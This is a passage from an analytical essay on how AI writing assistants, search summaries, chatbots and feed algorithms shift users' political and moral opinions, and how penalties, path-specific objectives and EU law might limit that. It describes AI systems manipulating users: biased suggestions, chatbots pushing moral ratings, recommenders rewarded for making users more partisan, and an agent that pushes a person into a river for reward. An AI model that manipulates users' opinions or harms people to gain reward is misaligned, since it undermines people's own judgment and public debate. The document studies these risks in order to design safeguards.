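There is evidence that a biased writing tool can shift its users' opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a social issue while an assistant offered autocomplete suggestions that favored one side, and in a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

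Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments that people were given to read. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion have in a sense written the argument themselves. The influence was similar across political leanings, as one would expect of an aligned nudge.

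Just reading AI-generated text also seems to be enough to change opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock pages of search results, some with an AI-generated summary and some without. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than people who saw none. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but its position made no such difference to intentions or policy support.

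The researchers chose the slant in both cases, so the experiments show that people's opinions shift toward a slant but give little evidence about which way ordinary products lean. The edited posts provide that evidence, since those models leaned in a consistent direction without being told to. Together, these findings make it quite plausible that AI systems nudge many users in the same direction. They don't show how large the effect would be in a real network, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on an online platform to measure it.

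### Chatbots that push different people in different directions

An AI system can have a different conversation with each user. In three experiments, the AI's position either depended on what each participant already thought or was balanced against their view, so participants could shift in opposite directions.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot that kept off moral questions. If a rating was above 5, the first chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, it argued for a stricter view. Forty-seven people rated the scenarios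 again about two weeks later. For the 26 of them who had ratings on both sides of the midpoint, the averages were:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The push toward strictness raised ratings by about 16 points on a 0-to-100 scale straight after the conversation, and the push toward leniency lowered them by about 5. The paper reports these effects as 1.58 and 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which are large for a short chat. The abstract describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings wasn't statistically significant in either direction, so it is safer to say that the effects lasted. The size of the largest effect at follow-up is also uncertain, because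 it is 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the results.

Another reason for caution is that people who give an unusually low or high rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if no one has argued with them. Ratings of the neutral scenarios started near the middle of the scale, so their stability doesn't rule this out as an explanation. Teng and colleagues say their additional analyses do rule it out.

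If the effects are real, a penalty on the mean can miss them. Each rating that the chatbot raised went up by 1.25 points and each one that it lowered went down by 0.39, so in a population with roughly three lowered ratings for every raised one, the average wouldn't change. The variance and W1 would both change, because the ratings would have moved closer together.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues found much less opinion change in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction. Their study had 266 participants and covered 50 controversial topics. A GPT-4o chatbot argued against each participant's view for at least ten minutes. In one version, the chatbot had personal information about the participant. A control group instead read a statement opposing their view and could search the web.

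The average absolute change, which is the plain per-user sum, was 0.75 on a five-point scale in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the control. So most of the recorded change occurred without any conversation, and a designer without a control group would have attributed all of it to the chatbot.

The paper concludes that human opinions barely shifted, but its estimates are too imprecise to say that with much confidence. For the standard chatbot, the 95 percent interval for the extra change runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, and the upper end equals about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The absolute value also doesn't show whether people moved toward the chatbot's view or away from it.

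The chatbots moved much further than the people. On average, the gap between the standard chatbot and its user shrank from 3.5 to 1.7 points on the same scale, mostly because the chatbot had drifted toward the user. In the slider experiment by Wu and colleagues, people held a view more strongly after the AI had agreed with it in 28.7 percent of all responses. That figure combines opinions with factual claims, on which the AI was always right, so the effect for opinions alone may be smaller. If chatbots in ordinary use drift toward whatever each user thinks, they might strengthen opposite views in different people. This would be mean-preserving polarization, and it would not require any political slant in the model.

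The opinion statements in that experiment also give a rough idea of how much turnover an AI system could cause. The AI supported the participant's initial view half the time and opposed it the other half. Afterwards, the share of ratings on the AI's side had risen from 50.0 to 65.2 percent, so at least 15 percent of ratings switched to its side. If equal numbers switched in each direction, total support for the statements would have stayed the same. Without a control group, though, we can't tell how many would have switched without the AI.

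### Feeds on real platforms

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is the clearest case outside the laboratory of opinions shifting in the same direction. Of the 4,965 participants, 24 percent had been using the chronological feed. In that group, switching to the algorithmic feed raised the share with a negative view of President Zelensky of Ukraine from 33.4 to 40.9 percent. It also made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

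These averages can't rule out that people switched in opposite directions. Under the limits on switching that apply to any yes-or-no outcome, the algorithm may have turned anywhere from none to 33.4 percent of people away from the negative view of Zelensky, while bringing a larger share toward it. The shift may also have been uneven. On the Trump investigations, the effect was larger for statements that fewer people agreed with, which Gauthier and colleagues take as a sign that it was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters.

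Switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on the political attitudes of the other 76 percent, who already used it. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm on X had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

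A penalty could easily miss opinion change that the system has already caused if the designer estimates the no-system baseline by turning the system off for some current users. Those users and the users who keep the system all carry the effects of earlier exposure, so the measured difference between the groups can be near zero even though the system has changed people's opinions. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a related point about polarization. Past recommendations may have shaped which people a user follows, and a chronological feed still contains posts that those people found through the algorithm and shared.

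Feeds can also change the distance between political camps. X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on this distance, but Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X that changed affective polarization by moving posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down the feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extends this approach to five alternative ranking algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarization. Its ten main outcomes include polarization, empathy between groups and support for partisan violence. Measuring such outcomes can reveal two camps moving together or apart even when the average position of all users is unchanged.

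### Do users become more alike?

Opinions could also converge until few different views are left. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this can happen through a feedback loop. A language model learns its users' beliefs and repeats them to the users, who take the repetition as independent confirmation. In the paper's simulation, 100 AI agents stood in for people and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the group's views. On one topic the agents began in two camps, and after 200 rounds almost all held nearly the same position. Comparing the variance of opinions before and after would clearly show this change, but comparing the means might not.

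Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after new model versions came out and stayed lower, although in some cases it rose again over time. This is fairly indirect evidence of opinion change, because someone can write about fewer subjects without changing any opinion, and a new version may attract different users.

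### How common are swaps?

Even without AI, many individual changes of opinion cancel out across a population. The British Election Study found that 43 percent of voters switched parties between the 2010 and 2015 elections, but in the official results, the parties that grew gained only about 18 points of vote share combined. More than half of the switching therefore canceled out. Those voters had five years to change their minds and several parties to choose from, so we can't infer from these figures how many offsetting changes an AI system would cause.

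Persuasion may seldom cause swaps. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) that different groups respond to the same political information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts. If he is right, a message that persuades Democrats will also tend to persuade Republicans, and a system that sends everyone the same message will cause aligned nudges and few swaps. The experiments with writing assistants fit this view, since participants of every leaning moved in a similar way.

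But the argument applies to people who receive the same information. A recommender shows each user something different, and a chatbot can argue for gun control with one person and against it with another. If both users respond as Coppock describes, they will move in opposite directions. His claim is also about the average response of groups, so some members of each group may move the other way.

Some results don't fit the claim well. X's effect may be concentrated among loyal Trump supporters, and in the study by Wu and colleagues, 19.3 percent of responses moved away from the AI's position. Misreading explains part of this, but 12.2 percent of responses still moved away from the position that participants thought the AI had taken. Carelessness and random variation may explain much of the rest.

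The table sets out which patterns the main studies found and whether they could have detected a swap.

| Study | Pattern found | Could it detect a swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and colleagues, edited posts | Mostly aligned, with balanced flips on a few topics | Yes, in texts, because each edit has a matching original |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Aligned | Not from group averages |
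| *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* | Aligned | Not from group averages |
| Teng and colleagues | Opposed, because the chatbot pushed both ways | Yes, but with few participants |
| Jiang and colleagues | No clear effect | It would count the movement but not show its direction |
| Wu and colleagues | Movement in both directions, including many switches | Yes, but not how much of it the AI caused |
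| Gauthier and colleagues | Aligned | Not from group averages |

Aligned nudges are the better-supported concern for a tool that gives all its users the same slant, such as a writing assistant. For personalized feeds and agreeable chatbots, opposed shifts seem at least as likely as aligned nudges, and the evidence on swaps is too limited to call them rare.

### Auditing a feature in use

Audits can check the output of deployed systems for slant without measuring anyone's opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this for X's "Explain this post" button, which has the chatbot Grok add context to a post. They ran X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, and classified 1,170 claims from the results. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and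 4 percent opposed it.

Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points, which is a push in one direction. It also supported posts on either side far more often than it opposed them. If people mostly read posts they already agree with, this general tendency to support posts could move the two sides further apart, and a measure of the overall slant wouldn't include it.

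The researchers then removed X's four guidelines for Grok one at a time. Only one, an instruction to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives," significantly increased the pro-life lean, and without it the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. So a company can change the slant by editing a sentence, and outsiders can easily check the result when the instructions are public. But the audit didn't measure people's opinions, so it can't be used to calculate either a summed per-user penalty or a population penalty.

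## Are the changes that slip through harmful?

Penalties that compare the whole population before and after miss swaps, in which users exchange opinions, and many penalties that add up individual changes miss small nudges in the same direction. These gaps matter only if the missed changes are harmful. The argument against swaps concerns the system's effect on individuals, while the argument against nudges concerns its effect on a vote, so a designer can accept one argument and reject the other.

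### What a swap does to the people in it

In case C, 25 people at 40 swapped positions with 25 people at 60. Suppose the system caused this by showing all fifty a series of alarming stories, because alarmed people click more. The vote is still tied, but someone who later learns why they changed their mind about gun control has an obvious complaint, which remains even though someone else moved the other way.

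Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. On one common account, a manipulator bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by playing on fear. On another, a manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it gives the person good reasons. The second account fits recommenders well, since training for clicks favors stories people click on, whether or not they are good evidence. Some accounts of autonomy also ask whether the person would still stand by the opinion after learning how they came to hold it. All of these accounts apply to one person at a time, so their answer for one person doesn't depend on how someone else's opinion changed.

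Swaps may even damage the vote. If all 500 pairs swapped, the result would still be 500 to 500, but everyone would be voting for a view the system had given them. People who value elections because they reflect citizens' own judgment could reasonably object to that.

Economists call a measure *anonymous* if it stays the same when people trade places. Suppose Ann has €200 and Ben has €100, and a thief moves €100 from Ann's account to Ben's. Any anonymous measure of their wealth stays the same, because one of them still has €200 and the other €100. Anonymity makes sense for a measure of inequality, which shouldn't depend on which people are rich. Vote counting is anonymous for a similar reason. But the thief still robbed Ann, and nobody could tell this from the distributions of wealth before and after the theft alone.

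The mean, the variance and W1 are anonymous, meaning they don't depend on who holds which opinion, so they can't reflect a particular person's complaint. A sum over users does count each person's change of opinion, but it doesn't show whether the complaint is justified. If half of the fifty had changed their minds after reading a good argument, the sum would be the same.

### A one-point shift in a close vote

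Case A changed no votes because nobody stood within a point of the midpoint. Real populations usually have people that close to it. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 49.5 and a standard deviation of 10, and everyone above 50 votes yes. Yes gets 48 percent and loses. A system then moves everyone up by 1 point, and yes wins with 52 percent. In an electorate of a million, the shift changes the votes of the roughly 40,000 people who started between 49 and 50.

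Each of those 40,000 people has little reason to complain, because they were nearly undecided and a chance remark could have had the same effect. But the nudges decide the vote because they all push in the same direction, while chance remarks push in both. If a random half of the voters moved up by 1 point and the other half moved down by 1 point, about 20,000 people would switch to yes and about 20,000 to no, and yes would still lose.

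The number of votes that change depends on how many people are near the midpoint. Here about 4 percent of voters are less than 1 point below it. With a standard deviation of 20, about 2 percent would be, and in case A none were. Yet the average absolute change, the shift of the mean and W1 are all 1 point in each of these populations, because they measure how far people moved. The harm to the vote depends on who crossed the midpoint, so a designer who cares mainly about votes could instead penalize the change in the share of people above 50.

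### Can an effect be wrong if nobody notices it?

Parfit (1984) argues in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, that an act can be wrong even if nobody can perceive its effect. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit considers it absurd to conclude that nobody has acted wrongly.

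Unlike pain, an opinion of 50.5 is not bad for the person who has it, so the harm of a nudge has to come from its effect on the vote or on public debate.

In another way, the case against a nudging system is easier to make than the case against Parfit's torturers. Each torturer can claim to have made no difference, but a company whose system moves the whole population by 1 point can't, because without the system the vote would have gone the other way.

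The claim can be made again when several companies share the influence. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families mostly edit posts in the same direction. Suppose five companies' writing tools each move the whole population up by 0.2 points. Together they raise the mean from 49.5 to 50.5, and yes wins. If only one company had corrected its tool, the mean would have been 50.3 and yes would still have won, so no company alone changed the result.

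Parfit calls such results overdetermined, as when two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed. In 1984 he argued that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He later withdrew the appeal to sets of acts. *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, argues that it is enough to judge each act by its expected effects, given what the agent has reason to believe. None of the five companies knows how close the vote will be or how far the other tools lean, so each risks causing the change in opinion that decides the vote.

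Kagan (2011) also argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that individual acts matter. One of his examples is a factory whose smoke spreads so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from it, although thousands of such factories together make people ill. He rejects giving each factory an equal share of the blame, because a share doesn't show what would have happened if that factory had acted differently. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) gives a general form of the consequentialist answer. Either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger a large one, and the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

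In a reply to Kagan, Nefsky doubts that every case fits this pattern. If every angler in a village takes one fish too many, the stock may collapse even though perhaps no single fish made the difference. *What Is the Point of Helping?* accepts her reply and calls Kagan's approach untenable. Her objection has little force for votes, where the law fixes the exact number needed to win, but more for harms without a clear threshold, such as a public debate that gradually becomes one-sided.

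A different doubt does apply to votes. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky draws on the philosopher Mark Budolfson's argument that people may know enough about the slack in a supply chain to be confident that one purchase is far from changing anything. Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) counts voting among the problems of this type. If reliable polls put yes at 35 percent, the 1-point nudge in the example would raise it to about 39 percent, and yes would still lose.

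But a widely used system affects many votes. Parfit draws a comparison with a nuclear engineer who ignores one-in-a-million risks. With enough components and days, one of those risks will lead to a catastrophe. Suppose the same nudge reaches voters in 200 local referendums, where the yes vote would otherwise have been evenly distributed between 30 and 70 percent. If opinions are as spread out as before, the nudge reverses the result in the about 20 referendums where yes would have received between 46 and 50 percent.

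### When the change is an improvement

People also change their opinions because they learn something. Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace its water pipes, and a chatbot accurately tells residents that tests have found lead in the water. Everyone moves 25 points toward replacement, so the average absolute change and W1 are both 25, compared with 1 for the nudge that decided the close vote. Either penalty therefore discourages the accurate answer 25 times as strongly as the nudge. A designer who sets the penalty's weight high enough to stop the nudge may train a chatbot that doesn't mention the lead.

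A different baseline could help. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users' preferences with those the users would develop if they were omniscient, and they use the random recommender only as a practical substitute. Fully informed residents would know about the lead, so the chatbot would be penalized for leaving residents uninformed and not for telling them. But the designer would have to decide what fully informed people would think, which is much of what people disagree about on political questions. Random recommendations avoid this judgment, but the residents probably wouldn't learn about their pipes from them.

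### Removing the motive instead of counting the change

Another response is to look at how and why a system changes opinions rather than how far they move. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. They suggest political beliefs as a possible example. They propose that the system should gain nothing by changing these beliefs, because a designer shouldn't have to decide which ones to reward.

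They begin with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows run from the system's actions, through the things those actions affect, to its reward. If a path leads from the actions to users' opinions and on to the reward, the system can have an incentive to control those opinions. A *path-specific objective* removes the incentive by leaving that path out of the score. In their notation, the score for an action $a$ is

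$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the reward the system would get by taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, if the delicate variables $Z$ took the values they would have had under a default action $\bar a$.

Suppose a recommender chooses between two articles today and will recommend another tomorrow. The first has a 50 percent chance of a click, but it makes the user more partisan, which raises tomorrow's chance to 90 percent. The second has a 60 percent chance today and leaves tomorrow's at 60 percent. Ordinary training scores the first article at 1.4 expected clicks and the second at 1.2, so the recommender picks the first. A path-specific objective scores tomorrow's recommendation using the opinion the user would have had anyway, so tomorrow's chance counts as 60 percent in both cases. The scores become 1.1 and 1.2, and the recommender picks the second.

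The objective doesn't penalize change, so the chatbot can tell residents about the lead. The system can also adapt to changes it had no incentive to cause. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a person blocks an agent's short route to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long route for a reward of 1. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, though, it takes the short route. Similarly, a recommender could adjust to a user whose politics changed after losing a job, but would gain nothing by causing such changes.

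Farquhar and colleagues' method does not count opinion changes that the system has no incentive to cause. They say it is safe only if opinions are *stable*, meaning that such changes are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions, but they concede that stability seems hard to prove.

In the simulation used to test path-specific objectives, users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem with a "myopic" recommender, which optimizes only for users' current desires and so has no incentive to change them. It still moved users' preferences toward the same place as a recommender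 trained for long-run engagement, though not as far. On the researchers' measure, it did 40 percent worse than the recommender with a penalty.

A path-specific objective would not correct the slant of tools that edit people's posts. Their edits favor one side, but as far as anyone knows, nothing rewards those models for changing readers' views on gun control, so there is no path to remove. The objective could remove the incentive for a swap that makes users more predictable, so it does more to protect the individuals in a swap than the losing side in a close vote.

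Experiments can identify path-specific effects only over a single step, so for longer-run effects the designer has to rely on simulations or extra assumptions. Removing a chatbot's incentive to change its users' politics also doesn't restrict how it persuades them. It can still mislead them, so a designer who objects to deception would have to penalize misleading statements directly.

### How EU law divides the problem

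Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and Article 34 of its Digital Services Act reflect roughly the same two concerns. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting the behavior of "a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

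This works somewhat like a per-user penalty with a high threshold. A tool that shows its edits to the user and shifts opinions by a point would probably fall below it. The ban might cover a swap caused by deception, but only if the changed opinions affected people's decisions and someone could show significant harm.

Article 34 is closer to a population penalty. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from their services, including any foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Nobody has to show that the service harmed a particular user. But the article also covers effects on fundamental rights, which belong to individuals.

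Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the bias they found in AI-edited posts is problematic but legal. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its intended use is to influence elections or voting, and that isn't the purpose of a button for improving posts. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that bias in edited text would count as one. The duty to disclose AI-generated text mostly covers text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Disclosure might not help much, since warnings didn't prevent the shift in the experiments with biased writing assistants. The researchers also think it unclear whether judges would treat the bias as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, because a biased text need not be false or violate anyone's rights.

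The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, although Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The researchers don't discuss Article 5, although its thresholds probably support their conclusion.

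Their reading of "systemic risk" seems too narrow. They emphasize illegal, false or discriminatory content, but the AI Act's definition includes negative effects on fundamental rights or society as a whole, and its Recital 110 mentions democratic processes. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act doesn't require the content to be false either. These laws may therefore cover aligned bias, but it would be hard to prove that a small lean in edited posts has a foreseeable effect on an election.

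## Do combined penalties close both gaps?

A combined penalty has at least one per-user term and at least one population term. With suitable weights, it discourages both large opinion swaps between users and small nudges in the same direction. Small changes in opposite directions can still add almost nothing to the penalty, as can changes in which opinions tend to be held together.

### Three parts of the average change

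W1 is never larger than the average absolute change, as explained earlier. To see why the shift of the mean can't exceed W1, sort the opinions before and after, and take the gap at each place. Sorting a list doesn't change its total, so the average of the signed gaps is the shift of the mean, $m$. W1 is the average of the same gaps without their signs, and dropping the signs can only make an average larger or leave it the same. Therefore

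$$|m|=\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\left(x_{(k)}-b_{(k)}\right)\right|\ \le\ W_1\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i|d_i|=T$$

where $T$ is the average absolute change. It follows that $T$ splits into three parts, none of which can be negative:

$$T=|m|+(W_1-|m|)+(T-W_1)$$

These are a shift of the mean, a change of shape, and an exchange of positions. In the running example, with 500 people at 40 and 500 at 60, the parts are:

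| | Shift | Shape | Exchange | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all up 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: 50 move over | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: 25 pairs swap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: halves move apart | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shape part misses some changes in shape because it counts only movement against the overall shift. It is twice the average of that movement, measured place by place in the sorted lists. In case B no place in the list moved down, so the shape part is zero even though one camp has grown and the other has shrunk. To tell case B from case A, a designer can move the whole baseline up by the change in the mean and measure W1 from there. This recentered distance is 0 in case A and 1.9 in case B. It is a better measure of shape, but if it replaces the shape part, the three parts no longer add up to the total.

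The split makes the simulations by Lanzetti and colleagues, in which the mean stayed at zero, easier to interpret. Shape is 0.73 and exchange is 0.30 for the recommender that explored at every step, compared with 0.24 and 1.01 for the one that explored only once.

### The same problem with incomes

Economists who study income mobility compare the same people's incomes in different years, and they have encountered both gaps described here. Cowell and Flachaire (2025) point out in *Mobility and Mobility Measures* that the average absolute change is the same whether one income rises by $n$ or $n$ incomes rise by 1. In another of their examples, three people with incomes of 10, 20 and 40 end up with 20, 40 and 10. The average absolute change is 20, but two recent indices of upward mobility are zero because the set of incomes is the same as before.

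Fields and Ok (1996), in *The meaning and measurement of income mobility*, split their measure of mobility into growth in total income and transfers between people. Fields (2019), in *Concepts of social mobility*, gives the formula for the average absolute change. In a growing economy, with $x_i$ a person's initial income and $y_i$ the final one, it amounts to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|y_i-x_i|=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(y_i-x_i)+\frac{2}{n}\sum_{\text{losers}}(x_i-y_i)$$

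(The paper prints absolute values in the growth term too, but then the two sides differ whenever anyone loses income.) Growth corresponds to the shift in the mean. Transfers combine shape and exchange, so the formula gives both the swap and the polarized population zero growth and a transfer of 1.

Van Kerm (2003), in *What Lies Behind Income Mobility?*, separates shape from exchange by comparing the real data with hypothetical distributions. Modai-Snir and van Ham (2017), in *Structural and Exchange Components in Processes of Neighbourhood Change*, explain the procedure and apply it to ten invented neighborhoods. They isolate exchange by keeping the initial incomes but assigning them to neighborhoods in the final rank order. They isolate the change in the distribution by keeping the final incomes but assigning them in the initial rank order. They then divide that change into growth, which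 multiplies every income by the same factor, and a change in inequality.

Measured separately, these effects don't add up to the total. In the neighborhood example, which uses logarithms of income, the total change is 3.03, but exchange alone gives 2.38 and the change in the distribution alone gives 1.57, which together make 3.95. Van Kerm calculates each effect's contribution for every order in which the effects could have happened, then takes the average. Exchange then accounts for 63 percent of the total. Subtracting W1 from the total, as in the three-part split, leaves only 48 percent for exchange. Both figures are correct, so a designer who sets a limit on "exchange" has to say which one it refers to.

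The same ten neighborhoods also show all three parts. In plain income units, the average absolute change is 4.9, the mean rises by 2.9 and W1 is 3.1, so the split is 2.9 for shift, 0.2 for shape and 1.8 for exchange. Fields defines a separate index of exchange, the average gap between each neighborhood's final income and the income it would have had if every neighborhood had kept its rank. Here that index is 5.4, which is more than the total change. Defining exchange as what is left after subtracting W1 from the total change is more convenient for a penalty, because exchange then can't exceed the total.

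Seth and Yalonetzky (2021), in *A mobility decomposition of absolute measures of panel distributional change*, add up signed changes rather than absolute ones and give more weight to people who started out poor. They also find that the size of each part depends on the order of the steps, and argue for changing the distribution first and reordering people afterwards, as the three-part split does. In their measure, an exchange of places always counts as an improvement because someone poor has risen past someone richer. A designer penalizing opinion change can use the same arithmetic, but has no such reason to count a swap of opinions as an improvement.

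Van Kerm found that reordering was the main source of income mobility in Belgium, Western Germany and the United States. If the same were true of opinions, a population penalty would miss most of the change. But changes in income and changes in opinion have little in common, and there is too little evidence on opinions to say how much of the change is usually reordering.

### What a population term adds

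A designer who could measure the average absolute change $T$ exactly would not strictly need a population term, because keeping $T$ below 1 point also keeps W1 and the shift of the mean below 1 point.

One reason to add a population term anyway is to allow more change in individuals than in the population. People who use a chatbot to learn about politics will change some of their opinions, and a designer might accept an average change of 3 points. But this would also let the system move everyone up by 3 points. In the close vote described earlier, where opinions had a mean of 49.5 and a standard deviation of 10, that would raise support from 48 to 60 percent. If the designer also limits the shift in the mean to 0.2 points, individuals can still change by 3 points on average, but support can't rise above about 49 percent as long as the spread of opinion stays the same.

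The other reason is that noise hides a small shift much more in the average absolute change than in the signed average. So in practice, the limit on $T$ doesn't give the protection against small nudges that it gives in theory.

A per-user term in turn makes offsetting expensive. Under a population penalty alone, moving one group up for a gain of $g$ per point and another down at a loss of $h$ is worth $g-h$, however large the weight. Now add an absolute per-user cost of $L_1$ for each point anyone moves. The exchange moves two people, so it is worth

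$$g-h-2L_1$$

and the designer can make it unprofitable by setting $L_1$ above $(g-h)/2$. Moving only the first group is unprofitable if $L_1$ and the weight on the mean, $M_1$, together exceed $g$.

For instance, suppose $g=2$ and $h=0$. A per-user penalty alone would need a weight above 2 to stop the system from moving the first group. With a population term of $M_1=1$, a per-user weight of 1.1 is enough to stop both the one-sided push and the exchange. This is probably the best argument for a combined penalty, because the lower per-user weight allows more changes of mind that are unrelated to a general shift.

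The saving depends on $h$. In the news aggregator that Rossi and colleagues modeled, pushing people in either direction brings clicks. If $h$ is −2, the system gains as much from the downward move as from the upward one, so the designer again needs a per-user weight above 2 and the population term saves nothing. The calculation also assumes exact measurement, because noise smooths out the kink at zero that the absolute-value penalty relies on.

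The relative size of the weights also matters. Suppose a designer used a weighted sum of the average absolute change and W1 to choose between the two recommenders of Lanzetti and colleagues. The one that explored only once had an average absolute change 0.22 higher than the other's, but a W1 0.49 lower. Its total penalty is therefore lower unless the per-user weight is at least 2.2 times the weight on W1, so equal weights would favor it even though it changed its users more.

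### A combined penalty worked through

The trade-offs are easier to see with squared costs, which allow an exact solution. Suppose that each point of upward movement in user $i$ earns the system $g+e_i$. Here $g$ is the average gain across users and $e_i$ is the amount by which this user differs from it, so the $e_i$ add up to zero. The designer charges $L$ times the square of each user's change, plus $M$ times the square of the mean shift for each of the $n$ users. The system's score is

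$$\sum_i (g+e_i)d_i-L\sum_i d_i^2-Mn\bar d^{\,2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average change. One more point of movement in user $i$ raises $\bar d$ by $1/n$, so the best nudges satisfy

$$g+e_i-2Ld_i-2M\bar d=0$$

for every user. If we average this over all users, the $e_i$ drop out and $\bar d=g/\big(2(L+M)\big)$. Putting that back into the equation gives

$$d_i=\frac{e_i}{2L}+\frac{g}{2(L+M)}$$

The best nudge is the sum of a personal part, which depends only on $L$, and a common part, which depends on $L+M$. With $g=2$ and $L=1$, raising $M$ from 0 to 9 cuts the common part from 1 point to 0.1. The population term therefore reduces the common part, as the designer intended, without a higher penalty on personal changes.

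It does not address the personal part, though. In the running example, if $e_i$ is +2 for everyone at 60 and −2 for everyone at 40, the system gains 4 per point from the upper half and nothing from the lower half.

| | $M=0$ | $M=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the lower half | 0 | −0.9 |
| Change in the upper half | +2 | +1.1 |
| Shift of the mean | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average absolute change | 1 | 1 |
| W1 | 1 | 1 |
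| Variance (100 at baseline) | 121 | 121 |

The population term has cut the shift of the mean by 90%, but people still move just as far on average, and the two camps end up just as far apart. In the three-part split, 1 point of shift has become 0.1 points of shift and 0.9 points of shape.

The lower half is worse off than without the population term. At $M=0$ the system didn't move these 500 people, because it gained nothing by doing so. At $M=9$ it pushes them down, because their movement helps cancel the shift in the others. This happens to any user whose gain per point is less than a fraction $M/(L+M)$ of the average. With these weights the fraction is 90 percent, so the system pushes down even users whose gain per point is just over 10 percent below average. The squared per-user penalty keeps that push small but can't remove it, for the same reason that it can't remove nudges. An absolute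 per-user penalty could, if it were larger than the amount by which moving the user reduces the population term.

### Adding a term for shape

To stop the camps from moving apart, the designer can add a charge of $K$ per user for each point by which the variance rises above 100. If each camp moves outward by $s$ points, the variance rises by $20s+s^2$. Leaving out the common shift, which doesn't affect the variance, the score per user is

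$$2s-s^2-K(20s+s^2)$$

Its slope at $s=0$ is $2-20K$, so at $K=0.1$ the system no longer gains anything by driving the camps apart. Unlike a squared penalty, this one starts rising right at $s=0$, because the baseline population already has two camps and any outward movement increases the variance. With all three terms, everyone moves up by 0.1 points and nothing else changes.

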